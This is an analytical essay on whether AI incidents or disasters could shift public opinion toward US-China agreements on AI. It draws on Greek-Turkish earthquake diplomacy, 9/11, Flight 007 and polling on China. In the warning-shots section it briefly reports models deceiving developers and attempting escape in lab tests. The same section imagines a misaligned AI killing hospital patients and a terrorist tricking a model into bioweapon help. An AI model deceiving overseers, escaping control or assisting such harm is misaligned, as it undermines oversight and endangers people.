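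Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how AI companies promoted the idea of a race with China. The day after attending Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America had to win "the AI War". If such lobbying keeps leaders from acting, public attitudes would have to change enough to outweigh it.

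However, the survey asked about regulation, and a voter can want strict rules for American companies while opposing any deal with China, much as Dana supported the incident channel but rejected the treaty. *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, linked the poor reception of calls for cooperation to the fact that about nine in ten American adults considered China a competitor or an enemy. This suggests that the public's opinion of a rival may still restrain leaders even when its opinion of AI doesn't. But the CNAS figure doesn't show how many people would oppose an agreement, since those who regard China as a competitor can still want one.

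A better reply is that a crisis might change how much people care without changing which side they are on. Politicians can ignore a majority whose members vote on other issues, as Congress did with background checks for gun buyers. Some advocates of limits on AI similarly say that people care about the danger but aren't paying attention to it. A blackout could lead the existing majority to punish leaders who do nothing. A poll that measured only support for an agreement would then show no opinion shock, even though the politics had changed. To detect the change, pollsters would also have to ask how important the issue was to people's vote.

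### AI may give no usable warning

Critics who expect AI to be extremely dangerous are often the most sceptical about warning shots. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would kill everyone. An essay in the book's online supplement, *Will there be warning shots?*, compares AI with the Apollo programme. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced it to a probable cause, damaged wiring near a leaky coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. They changed the design, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon did so. When an AI model misbehaves, its developer can't trace the fault like this, so it retrains the model until the behaviour becomes rare, without anyone learning why it happened.

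Small incidents also wear out people's attention. Models have already deceived their developers and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and Yudkowsky and Soares describe the public response as "a collective shrug". The attempts were clumsy and the tests artificial, but a slightly more competent attempt next year will be old news. Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason for the danger to grow visibly in proportion to ability, since an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet.

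Even if an AI incident kills people, the public may blame the wrong cause. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development argue against waiting for a warning shot. In their hypothetical example, a misaligned AI system that runs hospital equipment kills several thousand intensive care patients. The news arrives from one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut, another blames a faulty software update, and a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on another explanation or stopped following the story. The group concludes that an event works as a warning only for people who already understand what it would mean, so campaigners have to persuade the public beforehand.

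Others have tried to specify what an effective warning shot requires. Advocates of an immediate halt to the development of more powerful general AI propose eight criteria:

- Likely: the event has to be plausible enough to happen at all.
- Timely: it has to come while there is still time to prevent the larger danger.
- Visceral: people have to notice it and feel its effects.
- Sudden: it has to happen over a short period, so that people don't get used to it gradually.
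- Unexpected: it has to surprise people enough to make them reconsider what they believed.
- Attribution: people have to see AI as the cause, whether or not it was.
- Backlash: it has to produce hostility to further AI development, where some events would produce enthusiasm.
- Response availability: a well-formed policy has to be ready, with advocates in a position to push it.

Their examples rarely satisfy all eight. A pandemic that began with AI-designed germs would be visceral and sudden, but investigators might never establish AI's role, and AI would look useful in the search for a vaccine. A cyberattack on a power grid is easier to attribute, but the public reaction depends more on visible disruption than on technical severity. In 2015 a cyberattack cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours and made little lasting impression outside the security world, whereas the 2021 attack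 on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, caused queues for petrol and drew in the White House. After either kind of attack, governments would probably buy more AI for defence. If a hostile state were behind it, the public would be angry at that state.

*Warning shots* adds that the public may no longer be able to recognize the same event as a warning. People get their news from separate sources, and advances in AI arrive so quickly that each looks much like the last. They also fear different things, from lost jobs to extinction, so an event that confirms one group's fear may mean little to another.

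The hardest problem is timing. A system capable enough to prove beyond doubt that superintelligence is dangerous might already be impossible to stop. An incident that people survived would have come from a weaker system, and the developer could blame that weakness for the incident. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a terrorist tricking a model into helping to make a biological weapon, and the laboratories responding that a more intelligent model would have spotted the trick.

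The same essay contains one of the better replies, which is that a disaster may not have to be attributed accurately to lead to the right policy. The United States responded to the attacks of September 2001 partly by overthrowing the government of Iraq, which had little to do with them, because officials who already wanted to do so used the opportunity. An AI disaster caused by a much simpler system could likewise lead to limits on superintelligence, provided that people in several governments had the policy ready. But officials who want a race could prepare for a disaster just as well.

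The eight criteria also set a high bar because they are meant to find events that would stop AI development. An incident channel needs much less. A government that is enthusiastic about AI can still want a call when a rival's system gets loose, so the channel requires no backlash and may not require much surprise. Yudkowsky and Soares made their remark about a shrug in August 2025, before the incidents of 2026 and the announcement of the SI Dialogue. Governments have since done more than shrug, though whether the incidents led to the talks is a separate question.

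### Where the two sides part

The disagreement is over five points. One is whether a crisis makes people more willing to make a deal with the rival, or angrier at it and more eager to race.

The weeks and months Kelman describes might be enough to agree an incident channel, but a treaty also has to be ratified and then complied with for years. The two sides of the debate also differ over whether public opinion causes agreements. Leaders may reach them for their own reasons and persuade the public afterwards, so a large opinion shock could accompany an agreement without causing it.

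They also disagree about whether AI incidents behave like earlier crises. People who cite Chernobyl assume they do, while people who expect patches and confusion assume they don't. If AI incidents are unlike earlier disasters, some of the critics' arguments are weaker too, because Kelman's discouraging record of earthquakes and droughts is weaker evidence about AI.

Almost everyone in the debate favours preparing for a crisis, but they expect different things from preparation. Chatham House, which wants governments to draft commitments in advance, accepts that using them would still depend on political will at the time. The campaigners who reject the cavalry idea want to prepare the public instead, because they think an incident's effect depends mostly on what people understood before it. Kelman is more doubtful than either. His thesis covers work done before a disaster as well as after it,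 so on his account a shared flood warning system doesn't by itself reconcile enemies. He does mention that American and Cuban weather scientists worked together for years while Fidel Castro was in power, most likely because their governments didn't know about it.

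## Whether sympathy after a disaster improves views of a rival

Kelman's doubts about disasters concern what governments do, but the public may respond differently. If one country suffers and its rival sends help, people on each side may think better of the other, and leaders who want an agreement may find it easier to win support for one. In the blackout example, Chinese engineers might help restore power in the United States, and Dana's warmth towards China might rise from 2 to 4. Something similar has happened in several real crises, which give some idea of how large such a rise can be, how long it lasts and what governments do with it.

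### Greece and Turkey in 1999

Greece and Turkey both belong to NATO, yet they came close to war over Cyprus in 1974 and over the Aegean Sea in 1976, 1987 and 1996. The 1996 crisis began when a Turkish cargo boat ran aground near two uninhabited islets, which Greeks call Imia and Turks call Kardak. It ended only after the United States intervened.

On 17 August 1999 an earthquake around the Turkish city of Izmit killed more than 17,000 people, and Greece sent medical and rescue teams. On 7 September a smaller earthquake killed 143 people in Athens, and Turkish rescuers went there. *Greece-Turkey Disaster Diplomacy from Disaster Risk Reduction* (Koukis, Kelman and Ganapati, 2016) describes people in both countries queueing to give money, clothes and blood, and a few offering their kidneys. After Greek rescuers saved a Turkish boy, Greece's largest newspaper printed "We all are Turks".

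AIM's *"People's Diplomacy" Spearhead of Greek-Turkish Rapprochement*, a report from Athens in October 1999, collects Greek polls that captured some of this mood. In a telephone poll of 805 people in Greater Athens, 37% said they now had a better image of Turkey and 3% a worse one. In a national survey the same month, 74% favoured direct negotiations with Turkey, an idea that Greek politicians and journalists had treated as taboo until that summer. Most respondents wanted talks although the survey's average sympathy score for Turks was only 4.4 on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 7.2 for Serbs and 2.8 for Albanians.

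Neither poll has an earlier figure for comparison. The 37% were also reporting a change in their own views three weeks after an earthquake in their city, which is a poor way to measure a sudden shift in opinion. The behaviour of sports crowds gives a rough comparison with the period before. In April 1997, spectators in the Turkish city of Bursa threw so many objects at a Greek basketball team that the referee stopped the match and officials cleared the stands. On 30 September 1999, a crowd in the same city gave another Greek team a standing ovation after it had beaten the local side heavily. But the two teams had opened the match by holding up a banner about friendship, so the crowd knew the occasion was meant to be friendly.

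The warmth faded within about three years, at least on EU membership, the question that mattered most to Turkey. Support for Turkish membership fell from 40% of Greeks in 2000 to 20% by the end of 2002 and stayed close to that level until 2006, according to Kostas Ifantis and Eleni Fotiou (in Tocci, Alessandri and colleagues, 2008), who call the 40% "unnatural". In May 2006, EUobserver reported a poll in which 64% of Greeks wanted their government to block Turkey's entry.

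The governments' cooperation lasted longer. In December 1999, three months after the Athens earthquake, Greece backed Turkey's candidacy for EU membership at the Helsinki summit. The Independent reported in 2002 that Greece had repeated its support, although the Greek public had largely turned against the idea. The two countries had signed 19 bilateral agreements before 1999, ten of them in the 1920s and 1930s, and they signed dozens more between 1999 and 2009. The thaw survived a change of government in each country and the death in May 2006 of a Greek pilot who was intercepting a Turkish military aircraft.

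Turkish opinion is harder to track over time. Çarkoğlu's *The view from Turkey* (2004) used a national survey from November 2001, two years after the earthquakes. It found deep distrust of Greeks and of Greek foreign policy, but also sizeable support for cooperative policies on every "sensitive issue" between the two countries.

### What the earthquakes added

Ker-Lindsay (2000), in *Greek-Turkish rapprochement*, challenges the widely held view that the earthquakes caused the thaw, because the high-level diplomacy behind it began before they struck. NATO's air war over Kosovo in the spring of 1999 had already opened communication between Athens and Ankara. In May and June the foreign ministers, George Papandreou and Ismail Cem, exchanged letters and set up a working group on easier subjects such as tourism, the environment and organised crime. The first earthquake struck about two months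 later.

Earlier earthquakes are better evidence for Ker-Lindsay's view than the dates alone. *Turkish-Greek Relations* (2023), citing *Analysing Greek-Turkish disaster-related cooperation* (Ganapati, Kelman and Koukis, 2010), reports that Greece also sent relief and rescue teams to Turkey after the Erzincan earthquake of 1992 and the Dinar earthquake of 1995. Relations did not improve after either one, and the Imia crisis came the year after Dinar. Those earthquakes were much smaller than the one at Izmit, and Greece had no disaster of its own that Turkey could respond to. Still, Greek help was not enough to change relations when the two foreign ministries weren't already talking.

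The earthquakes probably did help with timing. In the summer of 1999, much of the Greek political establishment, including Papandreou's predecessor as foreign minister, opposed the policy he was pursuing. By the autumn, 74% of the public supported talks and his opponents struggled to get a hearing. Dropping Greece's objection to Turkey's candidacy at Helsinki would have been riskier without that support. Greek policymakers also had a strategic reason to drop it, because they had come to think Turkey would be less dangerous inside the EU than outside it. The EU also promised to review by the end of 2004 whether candidates had settled their border disputes or taken them to the International Court of Justice, which Greece wanted. Greeks later changed their minds about Turkish membership, but Turkey kept its candidate status.

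Greece and Turkey never extended their cooperation to their main quarrel, which was over territory. When Turkey's prime minister visited Athens in 2010, the two governments signed 21 agreements and memoranda, all on subjects such as education, energy and tourism. They also discussed the territorial disputes but did not resolve them.

The 1999 earthquakes had brought the Greek and Turkish publics together, and the two governments' cooperation on disasters is the closest parallel to an incident channel. Within weeks of the earthquakes, their ministers announced a joint disaster response unit, which the UN General Assembly endorsed that November. The governments signed the protocol in 2001, but the unit did not hold its first real-time joint exercise until December 2010. Both countries also offered to run tsunami warning centres for the eastern Mediterranean. Neither centre shared its automatic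 tide gauge readings online, which Koukis and his colleagues see as a sign of the unresolved disputes over the Aegean. Sharing live data is harder than forming a joint rescue team, which needs little more than goodwill, because it involves deciding whose waters the gauges are in. An incident channel that has to carry technical details about a rival's AI systems may also need more than goodwill.

### Later earthquakes between the same rivals

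Greece and Turkey have had two more chances to repeat the thaw that followed their 1999 earthquakes. The first came in October 2020, when an earthquake struck the Aegean coast while the two countries were quarrelling over Turkish gas exploration in disputed waters. The Greek prime minister, Kyriakos Mitsotakis, telephoned the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, with condolences, and Washington praised their "earthquake diplomacy". *Disaster Diplomacy Will Not Reconcile Turkey and Greece*, from the German research institute SWP, predicted that nothing would come of it because relations were not already improving.

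Greece was among the first countries to send help after earthquakes struck southern Turkey on 6 February 2023. Balta and Grigoriadis (2024), in *The Evolution of Public Opinion in Greece and Turkey (2021-2023)*, had already run four rounds of simultaneous surveys in both countries, and they ran a fifth that July. They can therefore compare answers to the same questions before and after the disaster, which nobody can do for 1999.

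| | Greeks, Nov 2022 | Greeks, July 2023 | Turks, Nov 2022 | Turks, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about a military clash between the two countries | 66.9% | 55.5% | 44.2% | 25.2% |
| Approve of their own government's policy towards the other country | 50% | 38.4% | 38.8% | 30.3% |

The pollsters interviewed about 1,000 Greeks each time. Chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than about four points between samples of that size, so the fall in Greek worry is real. Worry fell further in Turkey, the country that received the help, as one would expect if sympathy was the cause.

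But both countries also held elections in those eight months, and tensions in the Aegean, which had dominated relations before the earthquakes, eased. Stelgias adds in *Momentary Partners* that a second disaster came a few weeks after the earthquakes, when a train crash in Greece killed dozens of people and Turkey sent condolences. Only 33.4% of Greek respondents and 44% of Turkish respondents thought that Greece's part in the rescue might improve relations. Balta and Grigoriadis read the surveys as evidence that opinion responds to the political climate and improves when relations do.

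Approval of each government's policy fell while fear of war was also falling. Some respondents may have thought their government was being too soft on the neighbour and others that it was doing too little, but the figures don't distinguish between the two. A government that makes peace with a rival after a disaster therefore can't assume that its voters will approve.

The public's wish for dialogue almost certainly predated the earthquake. In February 2021, a few months after a naval confrontation in the eastern Mediterranean, about 59% of Greeks and 70% of Turks believed that dialogue and understanding could settle the two countries' disputes more easily. Ten months after the earthquake, Erdoğan visited Athens for the first time in six years, and the two governments signed a declaration on good neighbourly relations along with fifteen accords. In a later Greek poll reported in To Vima's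 *Poll*, 76.4% still considered Turkey a threat.

People also forget, or come to doubt, what earlier sympathy achieved. The best-known case of a disaster bringing rivals together is the 1999 earthquake in Turkey, after which Greece sent help. In 2023, only 29.1% of Greeks and 36.1% of Turks believed that this help had improved relations.

### Russia and Iran after 11 September 2001

Greeks and Turks helped each other after earthquakes. Rivals have also helped after deliberate attacks. Russia and Iran both helped the United States against the people responsible for the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI incident caused by a criminal group might lead to the same kind of help.

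Before the September 11 attacks, Russians disliked the United States less than the Cold War might suggest. *After the Thaw* (Levada, 2001), written that spring, reported that 70% of Russians rated the United States a great country, while only 39% rated Russia one. Americans were more reserved about Russia. *Viewing 9/11 From Moscow* (The Moscow Times, 2021) reported that Russians felt deep sympathy after the attacks, mixed with some satisfaction. One man offered his condolences and explained at length why the two civilised countries should become allies again, then added, "Well, you wanted to be the only superpower".

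The sympathy didn't prevent a collapse in Russian opinion of the United States over Iraq eighteen months later, in 2003. Denis Volkov of the Levada Center, an independent Moscow pollster, counts four bursts of Russian hostility to the United States between the early 1990s and 2015, over Kosovo, Iraq, Georgia and Ukraine. Each built up within one or two months, and all except the last faded just as quickly (*How Russians Fell Out of Love With Uncle Sam*, 2015). Favourability towards a rival also moves a good deal without a war or disaster. According to the Levada Center, 40% of Russians viewed the United States positively in March 2021, 31% in May and 39% in August. A ten-point rise after a disaster would be about as large as the swings that ordinary quarrels produce.

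American opinion of Russia followed a similar course. In Gallup polls, 40% of Americans rated Russia favourably in 2000, 52% in 2001 and 66% in 2002. Gallup usually asks this question in February, so the rise to 52% probably came before the September 2001 attacks. The figure was still 63% in early 2003, but fell to 41% in March, after Russia had opposed the invasion of Iraq. It recovered from 2004. The attacks also increased Americans' support for their own president, which is known as a rally effect and is separate from their opinion of Russia.

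In those eighteen months the two governments did reach an agreement on weapons, the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, under which each country would cut its deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 by 2012. President Vladimir Putin had been the first foreign leader to telephone President George W. Bush after the attacks, and Russia had accepted American bases in Central Asia for the war in Afghanistan. But both presidents had said before the attacks that they wanted deep cuts, and the treaty had no inspection rules of its own. In December 2001, when sympathy was still fresh, Bush had also announced that the United States would leave the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, although Russia wanted to keep it. Sympathy made the Moscow Treaty easier to present to the public, but it did not stop either government from doing what it had already planned.

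Iran's help was more practical, and the goodwill ended sooner. Its government condemned the attacks, and some people in Tehran held candlelit vigils. Iran had its own reasons to oppose the Taliban, whose fighters had killed Iranian diplomats in 1998. At the Bonn conference of December 2001, its diplomats worked with the Americans to form a new Afghan government. In January 2002, Israel seized a ship carrying weapons that American officials linked to Iran, and on 29 January Bush named Iran, along with Iraq and North Korea, as part of an "axis of evil". Quiet contacts continued for another year or so, but the cooperation over Afghanistan did not extend to other issues.

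There are few polls of Iranian views of the United States to compare, because conducting them was dangerous. In September 2002 Iran's state news agency published one in which about three-quarters of respondents favoured talks with Washington, and courts later jailed several of the pollsters. This poll alone can't show whether sympathy after the September 11 attacks had raised support for talks. Most respondents favoured them even though President Bush had called Iran part of an "axis of evil" eight months earlier, but neither government acted on the result.

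### Aid to Pakistan and Indonesia

The best measurements of how help after a disaster changes opinion come from Pakistan and Indonesia, which were not rivals of the United States. Pakistan was an ally in the war in Afghanistan, and Indonesia was a partner, though Washington had quarrelled with it over the Indonesian army's conduct. Both countries are mainly Muslim, and the United States was unpopular in both at the time, but neither public saw it as a lasting military competitor.

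An earthquake in northern Pakistan in October 2005 brought in many foreign relief groups. Andrabi and Das (2017), in *In Aid We Trust*, interviewed people in the region four years later. They had no survey from before the earthquake, so they compared villages at different distances from the fault line. Villages closer to it suffered more damage and received more foreign help. If the villages were otherwise alike, any difference in trust between them must come from the earthquake and the relief.

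Trust in foreigners, including Europeans and Americans, was 6 percentage points lower for every 10 kilometres from the fault, according to the working-paper version of *In Aid We Trust*. Trust in local people did not change with distance, which suggests that the disaster did not simply make survivors more trusting of everybody. Andrabi and Das conclude that the aid and the presence of foreigners in the villages raised trust in foreigners.

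The relief in Pakistan was unusually good, and little of it seems to have come from the United States' enemies. Hudson Institute's *U.S. Disaster Aid Changes Minds in Pakistan* notes that under 1% of people in the devastated areas said Islamist charities had helped them, although news reports had often credited those charities with winning support there.

An analyst at the Center for Global Development, writing during the Pakistani floods of 2010, doubted that American aid would have the same effect again. Attitudes had changed because people met aid workers, and with more than a fifth of the country under water, few victims would meet any. The analyst also noted that the study measured trust in foreigners, not in their governments' policies. A villager can think well of an American doctor and still oppose American foreign policy. National polls by the Pew Research Center support this caution.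 The share of Pakistanis with a favourable opinion of the United States was 23% in the spring before the earthquake, 27% the following year and 15% in 2007.

Help from a rival after an AI incident may do little to improve public opinion, because few people would see it. If Chinese engineers helped end an American blackout, they would probably do it by sending data or a software fix to a few specialists. Almost no Americans would meet the engineers, and most would learn of their help from news reports that American politicians could dispute.

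The tsunami of December 2004 killed well over 100,000 people in Indonesia, most of them in Aceh. American ships stayed off the coast for weeks and flew in food, water and medical help. In Pew's survey the next spring, 38% of Indonesians had a favourable view of the United States, up from 15% in 2003. Favourability had been 61% in 2002 and collapsed when the United States invaded Iraq, so some of the rise in 2005 probably came from anger over the war fading. It fell to 30% in 2006, then reached 63% in 2009, after the election of Barack Obama, who had lived in Jakarta as a child. That was a larger gain than the one after the tsunami.

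Pew also asked Indonesians in 2005 whether the American relief effort had given them a more favourable view of the United States, and 79% said it had. Only 38% had a favourable view of the country. These results are compatible, since someone's opinion can improve from very bad to fairly bad. But a reader who saw only the 79% would greatly overestimate what the aid had achieved.

The US government restored full military ties with Indonesia in November 2005. It had wanted closer cooperation against terrorism since 2001, so the relief effort seems to have removed a political obstacle in the United States more than it changed anyone's aims.

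### Why the statistical studies disagree

A few cases, most of them famous because something happened afterwards, can't show how disasters usually affect rivals. Studies of more cases have reached apparently contradictory conclusions.

Akcinaroglu and colleagues, the optimists on this question, traced changes in the Greek–Turkish and Indian–Pakistani rivalries over time. They used content analysis, which means coding texts systematically, and then analyzed the resulting series statistically. This method suits a question about public feeling because it can follow the sequence from a disaster to expressions of sympathy to a change in policy. But the two rivalries differ in many ways besides the level of communal violence, so it's hard to be sure that violence explains why they developed differently.

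The blog post *Starting a War in the Aftermath of Disaster* (2010) summarises Travis Nelson's study of disasters since 1950 that killed at least 10,000 people. Nelson found "not a single case" in which an opponent began a conflict with a stricken country in the aftermath. Countries hit by a disaster, however, sometimes attacked others, most often when the disaster had set off or worsened civil conflict and the government had managed the recovery very badly. The 1970 cyclone in East Pakistan seems to fit the pattern. Anger at the poor relief effort fed the independence movement, civil war followed, and Pakistan bombed Indian airfields in December 1971.

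The absence of opportunistic attacks is reassuring, but so few disasters kill 10,000 people that it proves less than it seems to. Suppose there had been 30 such disasters in countries with a rival, and that each had a probability $p$ of provoking an attack. The chance of seeing no attack at all would be

$$(1-p)^{30}$$

This is still 5% when $p$ is about 0.095, so a true risk of nearly one in ten could go undetected. Thirty is an invented number, and a larger one would make Nelson's result stronger.

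Lee and colleagues found that sudden disasters shortened the time to the next militarised dispute, but they measured something different from the other two studies. A dispute can be a threat or a show of force, which falls far short of war. *Natural Disasters and Political Violence* (Global Challenges Foundation, 2019), a literature review, covers only violence within states, citing research that finds disasters unlikely to cause wars between them. It is quite possible that disasters cause more threats, no more wars and more public sympathy, in which case the three studies wouldn't contradict each other.

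The choice of disasters matters too. Nelson's threshold of 10,000 deaths excludes the Athens earthquake, and so the second half of the 1999 exchange. Death tolls also depend on both the force of the disaster and the competence of the government, since a well-prepared country loses fewer people to the same earthquake. If a study finds more conflict after deadly disasters, part of the reason may be that badly run states get into more conflicts.

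Another problem is that some places have more disasters than others. *Expecting the Unexpected* argues that when rival states foresee a disaster that could shift the balance of power between them, neither can credibly promise how it will behave, so they may fight before any disaster occurs. It separates the risk of disasters from actual disasters in the data and finds more interstate conflict where the risk is greater. Comparing rivals that suffered disasters with rivals that didn't would therefore make disasters seem to increase conflict, even if no individual disaster had any effect.

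The sympathy argument depends on whether the rival offered help and whether the stricken country accepted it, but none of these studies appears to take this into account. Lee and colleagues' average combines disasters in which the rival sent rescue teams with those in which it did nothing. If help improves relations and neglect damages them, the average is weak evidence about either effect.

To settle the matter, researchers would need a list of every large disaster that struck one of a pair of rivals, including the ones after which nothing happened. They would choose the disasters by physical force, such as the strength of the shaking, instead of by deaths. For each disaster they would record offers of help, the response, and whether the two governments were already negotiating. They would also need polls in both countries that asked the same questions every few months, so that the answers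 from before the disaster already existed. With such data, they could estimate

$$Y_{pt} = a_p + b_t + \beta D_{pt} + \gamma C_{pt} + \delta\,(D_{pt} \times C_{pt}) + e_{pt}$$

Here $Y_{pt}$ is the share of people in a pair of rival countries $p$ who support a particular agreement at time $t$. $D_{pt}$ is 1 in the year after a disaster and 0 otherwise, and $C_{pt}$ is 1 if talks had begun before it. The term $a_p$ accounts for lasting differences between pairs, including how prone they are to disasters, $b_t$ accounts for events that affect every pair at once, and $e_{pt}$ accounts for everything else. The effect of a disaster is $\beta$ without earlier talks and $\beta + \delta$ with them. If Kelman's thesis is right and the outcome is signed agreements, $\beta$ should be close to zero and $\delta$ should be positive, as the earthquakes of 1995 and 1999 suggest. For the sympathy argument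 to hold, $\beta$ must also be positive and the effect must last longer than a year.

Even this wouldn't be conclusive, because governments choose when to talk. Two countries that begin negotiating are probably getting on better for other reasons, and some of that improvement would be wrongly attributed to the disaster. A better test would compare earthquakes that struck just before planned talks with earthquakes that struck just after talks had begun, since governments can't choose when an earthquake happens. There may be too few such cases for a long time. Balta and Grigoriadis's surveys come closest to the polling half of the design, but they began only in 2021 and cover one pair of rivals.

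## Whether blame and fear make views of a rival worse

Goodwill after a disaster is usually modest, and among Greeks it was gone within about three years. Anger could be stronger and last longer. It may also be the more likely reaction to an AI incident, because people will want to know which country's company built the system that failed.

### The rally effect

When a crisis involves a foreign power, people often support their own leader more. The political scientist John Mueller gave the standard account of this rally effect in *Presidential Popularity from Truman to Johnson* (1970). He counted an event as a rally point if it was international, directly involved the United States and particularly the president, and was specific, dramatic and sharply focused. His list included military interventions, summit meetings with Soviet leaders and the launch of Sputnik. A president's approval tended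 to fall as time passed after the last such event.

Later researchers found that the typical rally is tiny. Lian and Oneal (1993) examined 102 American uses of force between 1950 and 1984 and found an average change of zero in the president's approval. Oneal and Bryan (1995) looked at 41 foreign policy crises from 1950 to 1985 and found an average gain of 1.4 points. The famous rallies are exceptions. George W. Bush's approval in Gallup polls rose from 51% just before the attacks of September 2001 to 90% two weeks later, and it was still above 60% after a year. His father's approval reached 89% at the end of the Gulf War in early 1991 but had fallen to about 30% by the summer of 1992. Smaller gains usually disappear within a few months.

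One explanation for the fading comes from the political scientist Richard Brody, who argued that a rally lasts while opposition politicians hold back their criticism. In the first days of a crisis they know little and don't want to look disloyal, so citizens hear only the president's side. Once the opposition starts to disagree, its supporters do too. If Brody is right, anger at a rival should also last only as long as both parties keep blaming that rival.

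Even when a crisis doesn't change public opinion of the rival, a rally in the president's approval can affect the chances of an agreement, because a president with 90% approval can sign agreements that a president with 40% approval can't. But few crises give a president that much freedom, and an AI incident that embarrassed the government might well reduce it.

### Flight 007 and the 1985 agreement

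On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines flight 007, a passenger flight from New York to Seoul. All 269 people on board died, including a member of the US Congress. The airliner had drifted hundreds of kilometres off course and crossed Soviet territory, most likely because the crew had left the autopilot on a fixed heading. Soviet commanders took it for an American spy plane. The Soviet government first denied shooting it down, then admitted it and insisted that the flight had been an intelligence mission.

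President Reagan called the attack a "crime against humanity", and Congress condemned it by 416 votes to 0 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. Americans already distrusted the Soviet Union, and the attack deepened that distrust. Reagan's approval rose by only about four points in Gallup's polls. He closed the American offices of the Soviet airline Aeroflot and let a transport agreement lapse, but he kept the Geneva arms talks and a new deal on grain sales.

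Narrow agreements still followed. In May 1984 the members of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, amended its founding treaty to say that states must refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. That July, while relations were still very bad, Washington and Moscow agreed to add a fax link to their hotline. In July 1985 the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum in Tokyo to connect their air traffic control centres at Anchorage, Tokyo and Khabarovsk, so that controllers could alert one another to an airliner in trouble or off course.

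The air traffic agreement could survive the hostility because it didn't require anyone to settle who was to blame. In the American account, a telephone call would have stopped the Soviet Union from killing airline passengers, while in the Soviet account it would have exposed a spy flight, so either government could sign without conceding anything about 1983. When the three countries reached the agreement, Moscow was hiding the best evidence about the accident, the airliner's flight recorders. Soviet divers had recovered them within months of the attack, but Boris Yeltsin handed them over only in the 1990s.

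It also needed very little trust, because a controller who reports that an airliner is off course reveals nothing that radar wouldn't show. Aviation officials could work out the details, the US Senate didn't have to ratify the result, and Japan had its own reasons to take part, since Japanese passengers had died.

The timing makes the 1985 agreement weaker evidence. Almost two years had passed, Mikhail Gorbachev had become Soviet leader in March, and arms talks had restarted the same month after a Soviet walkout in late 1983. The memorandum could have come out of this thaw. The 1984 hotline upgrade and the aviation amendment are harder to explain that way, although the amendment didn't come into force until 1998.

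The memorandum is probably the closest precedent for an incident channel between the United States and China. Both deal with an accident that one side could mistake for an attack. An AI channel would be harder to run, because nobody can see an escaped AI system on radar, and a government that reported one would be revealing something its rival didn't know.

### American views of China after COVID-19

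In the summer of 2020, Pew found that 78% of Americans put a great deal or a fair amount of the blame for the global spread of COVID-19 on the Chinese government's early handling of the outbreak. If blaming a rival for a catastrophe at home does lasting damage to opinion of that rival, Americans' views of China should have worsened and stayed worse.

The longest consistent record comes from the Pew Research Center, which has asked Americans since 2005 whether their opinion of China is favourable. *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* (Silver and Clancy, 2026) gives the whole series. Pew moved the question from the telephone to an online panel in 2020, so the figures from before and after the change can't simply be joined.

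| | Phone: favourable | Phone: unfavourable | Online: favourable | Online: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2018 | 38% | 48% | | |
| Spring 2019 | 26% | 60% | | |
| Spring 2020 | 27% | 66% | 19% | 79% |
| Summer 2020 | 22% | 73% | | |
| Spring 2021 | | | 21% | 77% |
| Spring 2022 | | | 16% | 82% |
| Spring 2023 | | | 14% | 83% |
| Spring 2024 | | | 16% | 81% |
| Spring 2025 | | | 21% | 77% |
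| Spring 2026 | | | 27% | 71% |

The largest fall in favourability, 12 points, came between spring 2018 and spring 2019, before COVID-19. The main event between the two countries in those months was a trade war. The pandemic therefore can't explain the whole drop from 2018 to 2023. At least one cause came earlier, and some of the apparent drop is due only to the switch from phone to online surveys.

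In phone polls, the share of people with a favourable view of China fell four points between the spring of 2019 and the summer of 2020, while the unfavourable share rose 13. The share with no opinion fell from 14% to 5%. So the pandemic did more to give an opinion to people who hadn't had one than to turn China's admirers against it. Favourability fell five points in both parties, from 20% to 15% among Republicans and from 30% to 25% among Democrats, most of whom had no wish to follow Donald Trump's lead.

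In March 2020 Pew asked the question both by phone and online. Online respondents were 8 points less likely to be favourable and 13 points more likely to be unfavourable than phone respondents. If the gap was the same a year earlier, an online poll in 2019 would have found about 18% favourable and 73% unfavourable. Favourability rose back above that level between the spring of 2024 and the spring of 2025, and the unfavourable share fell back below it a year later. By this rough estimate, views took five or six years from the start of the pandemic to recover to their 2019 level. They have not yet returned to their estimated 2018 level of about 30% favourable and 61% unfavourable.

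The estimate assumes a constant gap between phone and online answers, and it treats the slump as one event, which it wasn't. The worst year was 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, and the share of Americans calling China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. In phone surveys, that share had been 15% in 2012 and 26% in the summer of 2020, according to the Pew Research Center (2026). The Levada Center recorded bursts of Russian hostility to the United States that mostly faded within a couple of months. American hostility to China lasted longer, plausibly because new disputes kept arising and because, as Brody would predict, neither American party had an interest in defending Beijing.

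Answers to the "enemy" question can also change a lot for reasons unrelated to the country being rated. In January 2022, 35% of Americans called China an enemy. That spring the figure was 25%, although unfavourable opinion of China was higher than a year earlier. Russia had invaded Ukraine in between, and China may have looked more like a competitor by comparison. By spring 2023 the figure was 38%.

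### What ended the slump

The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) reported the first majority for engagement with China since 2019, when 68% of Americans favored it. In July 2025, 53% wanted friendly cooperation and engagement, up from 40% a year earlier, and 44% wanted to limit the growth of China's power. *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026) reported that the majority had grown to 57% a year later.

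A forced choice between two policies makes such swings look larger than they are. In 2024, when support for engagement was lowest, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs also offered respondents a third option, cooperating where appropriate and limiting China where appropriate. Fifty-five per cent chose it, including majorities of both parties. Many of the people who seemed to change sides in 2025 had probably wanted a mix of the two all along.

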